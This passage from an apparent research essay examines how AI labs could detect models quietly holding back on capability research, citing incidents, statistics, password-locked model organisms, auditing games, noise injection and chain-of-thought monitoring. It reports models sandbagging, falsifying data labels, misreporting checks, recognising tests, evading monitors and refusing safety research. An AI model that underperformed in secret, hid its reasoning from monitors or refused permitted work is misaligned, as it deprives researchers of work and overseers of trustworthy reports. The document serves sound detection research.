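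Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only in late August and deployed a fix for the first fault on 4 September, 30 days after the fault appeared. Its evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company said it had "relied too heavily on noisy evaluations". Privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read, and the faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints did not point to one cause.

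A hypothetical example shows why an average would have missed the early stage. Suppose the success rate was 20 percentage points lower for misrouted requests than for others. When 0.8% of requests were misrouted, the overall success rate would have fallen by 0.16 points, and detecting that would have taken about 1.5 million sessions from before the fault and as many from after it. Even in the worst hour, the fall would have been 3.2 points, just below what 10,000 clustered sessions would usually reveal. If engineers had known which requests were misrouted, they could have detected the difference by comparing about 100 sessions from each group. A lab looking for a model that holds back on a small share of its work would also have to rely on the average, because it has no list of the affected requests.

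A few weeks later, OpenAI investigated user reports that its coding agent, Codex, had become worse, with less conclusive results. The company had seen no immediate evidence of a decline in its own use or its main product figures. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that a dedicated team found no single large cause but several small ones, including slightly worse results on some older hardware and a bug that made the model switch languages in mid-sentence, which affected under 0.25% of sessions. People were also using Codex differently. During the investigation, OpenAI moved all its staff onto the same setup as its customers.

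In spring 2026, Anthropic again received complaints about quality, which InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) attributes to three separate changes in the product. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning on 4 March, which its tests had shown would make results only slightly worse. On 26 March, it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had once been idle for over an hour, so the model continued without a record of why it had made its choices. On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep answers short.

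The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test and the staff's own use of the product. An unrelated experiment and a change in the display had hidden it in most internal sessions. The instruction on length had passed weeks of testing. Anthropic found the harm only when it removed lines one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. Miller estimates that detecting a true difference of 3 points takes about 1,000 independent questions, even with no random variation in the answers.

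In each of these cases, users reported the problem before the companies' own measurements detected it. Researchers inside a lab might notice a decline sooner, since they know the work well. But these faults had visible symptoms, such as stray Thai characters and repeated steps. A model that left out its best ideas and still delivered tidy, working code would give users much less to report.

### How averages dilute a shortfall

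Measures of a whole lab's progress are even less sensitive, because the effect of a shortfall shrinks at each step from code to progress. Suppose holding back cuts the amount of merged code from eight times the old level to six. In Kwa's simple model, in which coding took up half of researchers' time before AI, the effect would be:

| | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code output | 8x | 6x | 25% |
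| Researcher uplift | 2.83 | 2.45 | 13% |
| Research acceleration, with computing power unchanged | 1.77 | 1.64 | 8% |

No current estimate is precise enough to detect that last change. METR's plausible range for how much faster Anthropic's capabilities were advancing ran from 1.3 to 3 times. Growth in computing power could also hide the loss. Kwa says that computing power is tripling every year, which in the same model multiplies the speed of progress by about 1.6 each year. That growth would take roughly two months to cancel an 8% fall.

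Part of this dilution reflects a smaller harm, because if Kwa's model is right, a lab that loses a quarter of its code output loses only 8% of its pace. But Kwa's model would show no loss if B wrote as much code as ever and didn't mention a flaw in the experiment the code was for. The lab might lose months that way while its code output stayed at 8x.

### Picking the top scorer

A lab that has to choose between models A and B will probably take the one with the higher score, whether or not the gap is statistically significant. With 75 single runs per model and a standard error of 8.2 points on the difference, a model that is truly 5 points worse will get the higher score 27% of the time.

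The winner's score is also likely to overstate its ability. Suppose five candidates are equally good, and each one's score has a standard error of 5 points, as it would with 100 tasks at 50% success. On average, the best of the five scores will be about 5.8 points above the true level, because the lab picked the luckiest. When the lab tests the winner again, its score will drop by about that much on average. Someone worried about sandbagging might conclude that the model started holding back after it was chosen. To avoid this mistake, the lab should retest the winner before adopting it and use the new score as the baseline for later comparisons.

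Comparing several candidates creates a similar problem. Five candidates make ten pairs, and if all five are equal, there is nearly a 30% chance that at least one pair will appear to differ at the 5% level. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, can correct for this with Holm's method, which requires stronger evidence when there are more pairs. With ten pairs, the one with the smallest p-value must reach the 0.5% level. For the 75-task test, this would raise the minimum detectable difference from 23 points to about 30.

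Picking the top scorer still works against a model that holds back during testing. If one of the five equal candidates deliberately scores 5 points lower, its chance of coming first falls from 20% to about 5%, and if it scores 10 points lower, to under 1%. The lab doesn't need to know why the score is low, because a low score counts against a model whether the cause is lack of ability, a badly chosen prompt or sandbagging.

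This can limit how much the lab loses when a candidate holds back, but the lab may not find out that it did. If the best of the five candidates held back, the lab adopts a weaker model and never learns what it gave up. Its loss is the gap between the best model's full ability and the adopted model's performance, which may be much smaller than the amount the best model held back. The method fails if all the candidates hold back equally, as checkpoints from one training run might, or if a candidate does its best only until the lab adopts it.

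### When researchers can use another model

A lab usually has several models, so its researchers can switch to another when one becomes less useful. OpenAI recorded a related shift in August 2026, in the week after it restricted work on Astra. Astra-class training experiments lost 59.2% of their computing power. The amount allocated to other classes of model rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall.

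Those three percentages imply that the other classes were already using about three times as much computing power as Astra, and that the total fell by only around 2%. OpenAI says the pattern is consistent with researchers moving some of their work to other models. Staff also told the company they had found other uses for the chips.

If researchers readily switched between assistants, the lab could lose much less than the full amount a model held back. Suppose model B can make a program 30% faster but holds back and delivers only 10%, while model A delivers 25%. A researcher who tries both will keep A's version, so the lab loses 5 percentage points of speedup rather than 20.

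OpenAI's data don't show that this would happen, because they cover experiments on Astra, not its use as an assistant. Everyone also knew about the restriction, whereas an undeclared shortfall would lead researchers to switch only if they noticed that B's work was worse. The figures cover one week, and an earlier shutdown had already reduced this kind of training. Before the new restriction, most of the Astra-class computing power had gone to testing safety and security improvements. The figures also count chips in use, not what researchers learned, so the experiments that replaced those on Astra may have been less valuable.

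## Do models hold back on AI research, openly or quietly?

The examples of sandbagging so far have all been hypothetical. Researchers have also produced real cases, mostly by training a model to underperform, telling it to, or giving it a reason to. Labs would worry much more about a model that held back without any of these, but there is far less evidence that this happens.

The kind of task a model holds back on also matters. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes two cases. On a test of dangerous capabilities, a model may hide what it can do to avoid restrictions. On safety work, such as reviewing code for security flaws, the poor work is itself harmful. Capability research doesn't quite fit either case. A model that held back on an AI research benchmark might avoid stricter safeguards, but one that held back on a lab's real experiments would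 slow the lab down, and hardly anyone has tested for that.

### Models trained or told to underperform

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes models trained to do badly unless the prompt contained a password. The password had to raise the score on at least one task by at least 10 percentage points, and the difference had to be statistically significant with 100 samples. Researchers can test detection methods on these models because they know which ones are underperforming, but they can't use them to learn how often ordinary models sandbag. The study treats them as an imperfect stand-in for a model that underperforms to serve some other goal.

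In 2024, van der Weij and colleagues produced a similar effect with an instruction alone. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) reports that they used the model's standing instructions to tell it to answer incorrectly whenever a correct answer might provide dangerous information. The model complied, although it readily gave the right answers under other instructions. This showed that a model can underperform on some topics and not others. But this model was following instructions, and labs worry about a model that underperforms without being told to.

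Small models told to underperform may not do so by avoiding answers they know. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) uses an idea from the tests psychologists use to catch people who fake an impairment. On a test with four options per question, guessing gives a score of about 25%, so a much lower score implies that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. When researchers told small models to underperform, the models favoured certain positions in the list of options instead of avoiding the correct answers. A lower score after such an instruction therefore doesn't prove that the model knew the answers it got wrong.

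### Models given a reason

In 2024, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, gave a model the goal of advancing human progress through mathematics research. It also told the model that it would not be deployed if it answered more than 50% of the questions correctly. *Lessons from a Chimp* reports that the model did worse with this warning than without it, and that it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform.

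This is stronger evidence than the experiment with direct orders, because the model had to work out for itself that failing would serve its goal. But the prompt supplied both the goal and the threat. A model that could answer nearly everything would also have to lower its score by about half to stay under the 50% threshold, and even a single run of 75 tasks would usually reveal a drop that large.

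*Propensities Please* (2026) describes a test closer to research work. The model answers 135 data-analysis questions, once each, as an assistant on a data-science platform. A note before each question presents it as part of a fictional test of whether the model could falsify research results. The model's instructions warn that models scoring too high will undergo "sabotage-removal", which would significantly affect their capabilities.

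This test counts a wrong answer as sandbagging only if a second model, GPT-5.6 Luna, reads the whole transcript, including the reasoning, and concludes that the error was deliberate. Because honest models also make mistakes, this rule avoids many false accusations, but it can miss real cases. Suppose a model gets 30 questions wrong, 12 of them on purpose, and its reasoning reveals the intention in only five of those 12. The test would report a sandbagging rate of 3.7% instead of the true 8.9%.

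### What the 2026 system cards report

Developers have also looked for unprompted sandbagging. For the Claude Opus 5 system card, Anthropic had a model grade 850 transcripts from tests of dangerous capabilities, 150 of them from AI research tasks. The grader rated 18 transcripts above the minimum on a ten-point scale of concern. Two of the 18 came from biology tests, and in one of those the tested model decided not to mention some limitations of its answer.

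In the other 16, from cybersecurity and AI research tests, the model found a way to score more points but decided that using it would be cheating, or would be meaningless given the purpose of the task. These models scored lower than they could have, but for a reason a lab should welcome. A lab that ranked checkpoints by score alone would mistake this honesty for a lack of ability.

Anthropic says it generally saw no signs of sandbagging that would have affected the results. Its monitoring of Opus 5 during internal use found no sandbagging either. But the sample of AI research tasks is small, and even if the grader would have caught every case, finding none in 150 transcripts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%. The tasks were also tests of dangerous capabilities, so they don't show whether the model would hold back on a colleague's real experiment.

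Anthropic had run a similar check on 1,000 transcripts for Claude Opus 4.6. The method relies on a model sometimes revealing its intention in its written reasoning. According to Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic thinks a model might not always do so, but would be unlikely to sandbag without ever mentioning it. Mowshowitz doubts this will remain true, and suspects it will fail just when the stakes are highest.

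The clearest case of covertly bad research in these cards comes from OpenAI. Apollo Research spent three days testing a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra. One task simulated research on the welfare of AI models, and OpenAI reports that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100 runs. In some follow-up conversations, Astra repeated the false claims to a person or withheld a correction.

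Sol's sample was much smaller, but its true rate is probably between 27% and 46%, so luck can't explain the gap between the models. In the control runs, where the prompt explained how inaccurate data would harm the welfare of models, Astra produced no false labels in 20,000 runs. At its earlier rate, it would have produced about 34, so luck can't explain that difference either.

The control runs don't show why Astra falsified labels. It might have been cutting corners and then taken more care once it knew that errors did harm, or it might have changed labels for the sake of other models' welfare and had no reason to do so in the control runs. Only the second explanation involves a motive for spoiling the research, and that motive would be specific to this task.

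A model can also fall short quietly by falsely claiming to have finished its work. OpenAI tested how often its models misreported their work, for example by claiming checks they had not carried out, on coding tasks chosen to provoke such behaviour. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol did this four times as often as Astra. Researchers lose useful work whether or not the misreporting is deliberate, but these results don't show that either model was trying to slow the work down.

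### An assistant inside a simulated lab

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, has studied research assistants more directly. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-5. Each model played a coding assistant inside Anthropic and was asked to improve, change or monitor an AI model. Another model wrote the user's messages and simulated the results of any commands.

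AISI varied the purpose of the research, the method, whether the assistant worked alone, and whether the model under study was the assistant itself. Most of the safety tasks involved a model's own values or behaviour, such as making a model less inclined to preserve itself or to mistakenly report suspected wrongdoing. AISI chose these topics because they had produced unusual behaviour in Sonnet 4.5 and an earlier checkpoint of Opus 4.5, so the refusal rates are probably higher than for typical safety research.

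AISI found no confirmed cases of sabotage by any of the four models. An automated grader flagged a small share of the transcripts, but people who read a sample of the flagged transcripts found only false alarms. In most of these, the model had made a poor choice and justified it reasonably. AISI's best guess is that the models occasionally misunderstood the scenario, though it could not completely rule out sabotage.

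What AISI did find was frequent open refusal of safety research by Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4.1 refused far less often, and GPT-5 showed no similar pattern. The models gave three main reasons:

- They disagreed with the aim. They often said, for instance, that self-preservation could be valid in some circumstances, or that models should be able to report wrongdoing.
- They objected to helping train themselves, which they said needed human approval and oversight.
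- They considered the task too broad or consequential, especially when it would directly change a released model or its training data. Sometimes they offered recommendations but declined to make the changes.

The purpose of the research affected refusals most. Whether the research would change the assistant itself made no overall difference. Letting Opus 4.5 reason lowered its refusal rate slightly. In some transcripts it first considered refusing, then decided it was overthinking the wider implications and should do the work.

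Models refused in two cases during AISI's own work. Sonnet 4.5 declined to help format text describing the test scenarios because it objected to research that used deception or tested for harmful abilities. In another project, it objected to editing transcripts so that models would mistake a test for real use. It complied after the researcher added a file explaining why the research mattered, but Opus 4.5 refused even with the explanation. These are only anecdotes, but they show that refusals also happened outside simulations.

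AISI later tested newer Claude models for Anthropic. It counted partial refusals of safety research. In a separate test, it started each model partway through a transcript in which the model already appeared to be undermining safety research.

| Model | Partly refused safety research | Actively continued undermining it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.1% | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9.4% | 0.8% |
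| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.7% | 1.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 7.2% | 13.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11.1% | 0.1% |

Opus 5 never refused a safety task completely, and it did not undermine any research when it started from scratch. In the second test, it continued to undermine the research in two of 1,482 cases. Mythos 5 had the lowest rate of partial refusals but by far the highest rate of continuing to undermine the research, at 13.6%, so a lab can't assume that the checkpoint with fewer refusals is the more reliable assistant. But the second test started each model in work that already undermined the research, so the 13.6% is not an estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do this in ordinary use.

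AISI also found that GPT-6 Astra very rarely refused safety research and never sabotaged it unprompted.

### The evidence on capability research

No published test appears to show a model holding back on capability research because it objected to the work. None appears to compare a model's effort on capability research with its effort on equally hard work for another purpose.

The closest evidence comes from tasks that Souly and colleagues call general research, in which the assistant had to improve a model's mathematics, write better tests or fix errors in how a model used its tools. Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 refused some of these tasks, but much less often than they refused the safety tasks. If they particularly objected to making models more capable, we would expect them to refuse general research more often than safety tasks.

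The test itself may have caused some of these refusals. AISI had instructed the model playing the user to look for misalignment, and that model sometimes made harmless tasks sound worse. For example, it turned a request to improve a model's mathematics into one to train a model to do students' homework instead of teaching them. When AISI removed the pressure to look for misalignment, Sonnet 4.5 refused less often, but Opus 4.5 refused slightly more. The general tasks also always involved a user, so they did not test how an assistant behaves when it does capability research alone.

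Two of the reasons the models gave could also apply to capability research. A model that objects to helping train itself may refuse to help improve its own mathematical ability, whatever its view of AI progress. A lab that counted every refusal of capability work as opposition to faster progress would therefore misread some of them.

### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, a good result may not carry over to real work. AISI measured how often models mentioned, unprompted, that they might be in a test, and how well they could identify a test when asked.

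Across all of AISI's scenarios, Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test 12.7% of the time without reasoning and 17.1% with it. Sonnet 4.5 did so 26.5% and 36.3% of the time. Opus 5 did so less often than either, at 9.8% when it started from scratch and 2.8% when it continued a transcript, mainly because AISI had made its simulations more realistic. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but AISI couldn't see its reasoning.

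A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. When AISI showed models pairs of transcripts and asked which came from a test, Opus 5 was right 95% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.7. Anthropic also used a tool to translate the internal activity of an earlier version of Opus 5 into short descriptions as the model audited expenses. When the model counted one receipt twice, the tool's output referred to a lenient grader, although neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned any grader.

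Some of this awareness comes from the task rather than from flaws in the simulation. On ordinary coding tasks, the models in AISI's first study could barely tell the simulation from real use. They found the sabotage scenarios easier to recognize as simulated, often because the stakes were unusually high. AISI argues that this matters less if the real work looks the same, because a model would then suspect a test there too. So a lab could learn more by replaying its own research tasks than by inventing dramatic ones.

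OpenAI's replay of internal coding tasks, described earlier, reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the replayed tasks and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model expressed this awareness, Astra still received about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol, close to the 53% in the full set. The gap between the models therefore did not depend on tasks where they openly suspected a test.

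In Apollo's tests, Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at its second-highest reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Because Astra did this so often and Apollo had so little time for testing, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment. Awareness can also make a model look worse. Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in simulated cybersecurity tests, and AISI noted that these attacks would be weaker evidence about real use if Astra made them only when it correctly judged that the targets were simulated.

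### What developers ask for

Anthropic's rules permit open refusal but forbid sandbagging. *Claude's constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, asks Claude not to sabotage tasks or secretly withhold effort on work that Anthropic or its customers assign. A passage that Mowshowitz quotes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* says that if Claude helps with only part of a task, it should do that part as well as it can or make clear where it falls short.

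Anthropic's constitution says Claude should act as a "transparent conscientious objector", which means being open about not helping, though it may keep its reasons to itself. It may object in this way even to requests from Anthropic. Mowshowitz thinks being open about holding back is a good rule for people too. The constitution applies to Anthropic's mainline models, and the company says some of its specialised models don't fully fit it. A lab therefore shouldn't assume that an experimental checkpoint follows the same rules as the model it sells.

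OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists maximising helpfulness among its general principles. That principle weighs against holding back, but it doesn't by itself settle how a model should decline. OpenAI also commits to further transparency when it significantly changes its models' behaviour. This commitment applies to the company and would cover a deliberate restriction like the hidden one Anthropic placed on Fable 5's help with AI development.

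A lab can count open refusals in its logs, but deliberately weak work may look like an ordinary attempt. OpenAI likewise says that, in safety research, someone who sees only a model's actions would struggle to tell deliberate underperformance from lack of ability.

This can make the more honest model look worse. Suppose models A and B each receive 1,000 capability tasks. A openly refuses 50 and succeeds on 80% of the rest, for an overall success rate of 76%. B accepts them all but quietly holds back on 50. If a judge accepts 80% of those 50 results, as it does with B's other work, B's success rate is 80%. The lab would score B four points higher, even though A's open refusals would have let it reassign those 50 tasks the same day.

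Even an open refusal can be counted as finished work. When AISI's assistants worked alone, they had a tool for signalling that a task was complete, and Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 often used it without attempting the task. A lab that counted those signals would discover the refusals only by reading the transcripts. AISI's system sent automatic reminders to continue, and in some cases the model reconsidered whether the task was really harmful and complied after two or three reminders.

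### Refuse, hold back or comply?

If checkpoint B is asked about faster AI progress and answers that it is dangerous, we still don't know what it would do when a researcher asks for help with a training run.

The best argument that a model would refuse openly is that Claude models have already done so when they disagreed with a research aim, and Anthropic's rules ask them to refuse openly. But those disagreements were mostly about changes to a model's values or behaviour, so they don't show that a general worry about AI progress would lead a model to refuse a request for faster code. Some models also complied after a reminder or an explanation.

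Quietly doing AI research badly might slow progress more than refusing to do it, because the lab could respond to a refusal by giving the task to checkpoint A or training B to stop refusing. Apollo's 2024 experiment showed that a model can connect a poor result with a goal in this way. A lab also can't assume it would notice, because Astra was able to underperform without detection when OpenAI instructed it to. But in both cases the researchers supplied the motive or the instruction, whereas B would have to act on its own motive, against its training, across thousands of separate sessions.

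The simplest prediction is that models comply with most requests. A typical request is to fix a library error or filter a dataset, which doesn't raise the question of whether AI progress is too fast. Models learn to complete such tasks in training, and Opus 4.5 sometimes considered refusing much more sensitive ones but decided against it. Claude also writes most of the code that Anthropic merges, which would be hard to explain if it regularly refused capability work. The published tests best fit a pattern in which models usually comply but are more likely to refuse openly when a task involves their own training or values. This evidence doesn't rule out models holding back slightly without saying so, because neither the amount of merged code nor the success rates in the logs would reveal it.

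The tests could miss sabotage in a similar way. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that a model might sabotage research only when it was highly confident of not being caught, or only in response to a trigger they had not tried. Running the same scenarios more times would not reveal such a model.

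## How can a lab tell holding back from inability?

If checkpoint B passes 50% of the lab's capability research tasks, 50% may be its limit, or it may be able to pass 60% and be holding back. The score fits both explanations, so the lab needs evidence that inability wouldn't produce. The below-chance scores that *Below-Chance Blindness* looked for would be such evidence, but a task such as speeding up a training program has no chance score to fall below.

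Researchers have looked for evidence that a model is holding back by giving it a little more training, disturbing its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and examining its internal activity or written reasoning. A lab could also check whether a model scores lower on capability research than expected from its other scores.

### A little further training

One or two worked examples can't teach a model to program, so if its score rises sharply after training on them, it probably had the skill already. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* on the kind of model described earlier, which imitates a much weaker one unless the prompt contains a password. They tried to recover the hidden ability without using the password.

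Training on a single good solution was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability on tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, and training on 512 solutions worked little better than training on four. Recovering the ability on a multiple-choice test took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains little information.

The quality of the examples mattered more than the number. When a weaker model supplied examples with many mistakes, the locked models ended up better than that model but often far below their full ability, however many examples they saw. The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, which needs no examples because it rewards the model for its own correct answers. This recovered most of the ability in programming but worked poorly in mathematics, where the locked model gave too few correct answers to reward.

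Greenblatt and colleagues warn that their models followed a simple rule, and that naturally hidden abilities may be harder to bring out. A failure to improve is therefore weak evidence of inability. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models that resisted reinforcement learning on AI research tasks while doing well on related work.

### Adding noise to the weights

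Random changes to a model's weights normally make it worse. But if something in the weights is making the model underperform, the changes may disrupt that before they damage the underlying skill, and the score will rise. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, added noise at about 100 strengths, repeated this with five sets of random numbers, and calculated

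$$\text{improvement ratio} = \frac{\text{best score with noise}}{\text{score without noise}}$$

When Mistral 7B, a small model, answered school science questions, the ratio was 1.07 when it tried to answer correctly and 2.44 when the prompt told it to fail. A classifier using only these ratios was right 96% of the time about models it had not seen.

In one case, Mistral Large did badly without being told to. It read a note saying that its developers wouldn't deploy it if it did too well at mathematics, and it then solved only two-thirds of 30 problems. In its reasoning, it cited the note as a reason to answer wrongly. Two versions of the model with added noise solved all 30 problems, and neither mentioned the note in its reasoning.

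These models were underperforming by a lot, which made the effect easy to see. If B could pass 60% of tasks but passes 50%, noise that removed the whole shortfall would give a ratio of only 1.2. A model that wasn't holding back could match that by luck. If it had an even chance of passing each of 75 tasks, it would reach about 61% in the best of 20 runs, a ratio of 1.22. The lab could rerun the best-scoring version to see whether the gain lasts, but the full procedure already takes about 500 passes through a test, which for MLE-bench would mean 900,000 GPU-hours. Tice and colleagues add that harder tasks may depend on more fragile skills, which noise could destroy before it revealed any hidden ability.

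### The auditing game

In both of those studies, the researchers knew which models were underperforming. In late 2025, AISI and its partners ran a game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, in which the investigators weren't told. One team prepared five models, two of which, Cedar and Oak, held back unless they received a password. Cedar held back on many kinds of task, and Oak only on hacking puzzles. A second team of three or four people then had 160 hours of work to find out which models were holding back, and on which tests.

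The auditors were right about one of the five models. They correctly suspected Oak of holding back, but they also gave each of the three honest models a probability above 90% of holding back, and they judged Cedar, which was holding back, to be the only model fit for release. The rules rewarded confident answers, so the percentages probably overstate how sure the auditors were. They had relied mainly on reading transcripts and trying different prompts. Some prompts that should have made no difference, including Bible verses, raised honest models' scores as much as those of the models that were holding back.

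The auditors then received another 80 hours and permission to train the models. They trained on one correct solution at a time, and Cedar's scores rose so much across several tests that the auditors confidently identified it as holding back. They also became less suspicious of one honest model. But they ran out of time to train Oak on hacking puzzles and wrongly cleared it, so they finished with two right out of five. When the researchers ran that training afterwards, Oak's score rose by about 35 points.

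The password had raised Oak's score by only 13 points, so the size of a jump after training can greatly overstate how much a model was holding back. Training also improved honest models. One gained 10 points on difficult science questions, and most reached nearly 100% at noughts and crosses, because the computer opponent always played the same way and the models could repeat the winning moves from the example. A lab that trained B on one solution to a benchmark task could mistake this kind of copying for a hidden skill.

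Training on one kind of task also didn't always reveal a shortfall on another. Training Cedar on a science question raised its score on hacking puzzles by 17 points, but training Oak on other tasks had almost no effect on its score on those puzzles. This is a problem for a lab that suspects B of holding back only on capability research. The lab can easily find good examples of other work, but training on those might not reveal the shortfall.

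The auditors also used a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's activations (the numbers it computes while working) as input. They asked each model to make statements in the character of an honest or a dishonest person, and trained the probe to tell the two apart. If holding back resembles lying internally, the probe should react to it. The probe did react on many of Cedar's tests, but the auditors weren't sure what it was detecting and gave it little weight. It also reacted to an honest model's frequent double negatives, and later analysis showed that it failed to detect when Oak was holding back.

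Noise worked less well than in the earlier study. When the researchers tried it after the game, the average improvement ratio was 1.09 on tasks where the models were holding back and 1.04 on tasks where they weren't. The ratio was typically about 2 in models that had only been told to do badly. Noise may therefore be much better at disrupting an instruction to hold back than holding back learned in training.

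The study doesn't show how often each method would work, because it had only one team of auditors and ten models, five of them from an easier practice game. It recommends training models on good examples of the task, whether or not anyone suspects them of holding back. This training removed the shortfall in both Cedar and Oak, even when it couldn't prove that there was one. A lab choosing between A and B could train both this way and then compare them. If B overtakes A, the lab can use the trained version of B without settling whether B had been holding back.

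### Asking the model

Later studies re-examined the AISI models with other methods. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked several models eleven yes-or-no questions about whether they underperform on purpose. The original Llama model, from which AISI had made Cedar and Oak, had not been trained to underperform but wrongly answered yes to three. One of the three was about holding back on hacking puzzles when it has tools, which Oak actually does. A smaller Llama model wrongly answered yes to six, while three models from other developers made no false confessions.

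*Introspection Adapters* (2026) used small add-ons that train a model to report behaviour it has learned. With an add-on, Cedar and Oak mentioned something like sandbagging in 33.0% of responses, compared with 15.8% for similar models that had other faults but didn't sandbag. This improves on the methods in the original game, but the reports didn't describe what the two models actually did. One such response should only about double the odds that B is sandbagging, so a lab that began with a 10% suspicion should end with about 19%. More responses would measure B's own rate more precisely, but an honest model could have an unusually high rate too.

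Targeted changes to a model might bring out withheld ability better than random noise does. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) describes a mechanism that auditors could use to design such changes. It also warns that someone could use the same knowledge to make sandbagging harder to remove.

### How far to trust written reasoning

A model that reasons in writing before it acts may state that it intends to hold back. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, says Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is less likely to write down incriminating information and has more control over what it writes. In ordinary tests, Astra was harder to monitor mostly because its reasoning was shorter and less informative.

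OpenAI also tested sandbagging directly by telling both models to do badly on 400 multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects, and accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. A separate model read their reasoning for signs that the mistakes were deliberate. When the instructions also told the models to avoid detection, this monitor caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11% of Astra's. On 50 software tasks, it caught none of Astra's.

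OpenAI's general monitoring system, which also monitors a model's actions, caught almost no sandbagging by either model on the multiple-choice questions. On the software tasks, it caught less than half of Astra's sandbagging, even when the instructions didn't mention avoiding detection. OpenAI concludes that if a model tried to sandbag covertly, the company would probably be "unable to catch it reliably".

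This changes what a lab can infer from reasoning that contains nothing suspicious. Suppose the lab initially puts the chance that B is holding back at 10%, and its monitor never raises a false alarm. If the monitor catches 98% of cases, finding nothing lowers that chance to about 0.2%. If it catches 11%, finding nothing lowers it only to 9%. A clear statement in the reasoning that B is holding back would be strong evidence in either case.

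These results show what Astra can do when told to, and OpenAI says that Astra is less likely than Sol to break safety and security rules overall. Reading a model's reasoning also still helps when a task requires a lot of it. When OpenAI asked Astra to solve hard mathematics problems secretly while writing code, a monitor with full access always noticed. But models are becoming able to do more without written reasoning. AISI estimated that Astra could solve competition problems that take a person about 31 minutes without writing any reasoning, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol, though Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. Leaving a promising optimisation out of a report may take far less thought than solving those problems.

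Astra uses a looped architecture, which passes information through the same layers more than once. According to Fortune (2026), several outside safety researchers feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until people couldn't read a model's reasoning at all. OpenAI is fairly confident that the architecture didn't cause Astra's greater control over its written reasoning.

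A lab can't easily compare how readable its models' reasoning is with how readable its rivals' is. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all report readability but define it differently. It proposes a common score from 0 to 4 for whether a person could follow the reasoning, though even a 4 wouldn't show that the reasoning was complete.

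### Scores that don't fit the pattern

Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, so a lab can predict a model's score on one test from its scores on the rest. A score far below the predicted one on capability research would suggest that something particular to that work is lowering it.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, show how accurate such predictions can be. They wanted to save the cost of running every test, not to detect sandbagging. They collected 2,604 public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, hid some of the scores, and predicted the hidden ones from the rest. Two numbers per model explained over 90% of the variation on benchmarks that the models shared, and half of the predictions were within 4.6 points of the actual score.

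That is accurate enough to decide whether a test is worth running, but not to conclude that a model is holding back. If the errors follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 6.8 points. A residual would then have to be larger than about 13 points to be unusual at the 5% level, so B's 10-point shortfall would not qualify.

Here is an invented example with a larger gap. The five tests use a scale on which earlier models scored about the same in every area, so the predicted score on each test is the average of the model's scores on the other four.

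| Test area | A: score | A: predicted | A: residual | B: score | B: predicted | B: residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 84 | 60 | +24 | 68 | 64 | +4 |
| Mathematics | 76 | 62 | +14 | 70 | 63.5 | +6.5 |
| Data analysis | 60 | 66 | −6 | 66 | 64.5 | +1.5 |
| Safety research | 52 | 68 | −16 | 68 | 64 | +4 |
| Capability research | 52 | 68 | −16 | 52 | 68 | −16 |

The last row alone would give a lab equal reason to suspect both models. But A is just as far below its prediction on safety research, so an objection to capability research wouldn't explain its results. A is excellent at coding and mathematics but weak at open-ended research of any kind. Its high scores in the first two rows raised the prediction for the last one, which made its best effort look suspicious.

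B falls short only on capability research, which is more worrying. But the same gap could come from little practice at writing programs for AI chips, a missing tool in the scaffold, or deliberate limits like those on Fable 5.2. The lab could learn more by giving B work that needs the same skill for another purpose, such as writing chip programs for weather forecasting. If those programs are also slow, B probably lacks the skill. If they are fast but its programs for AI training are slow, the purpose seems to matter.

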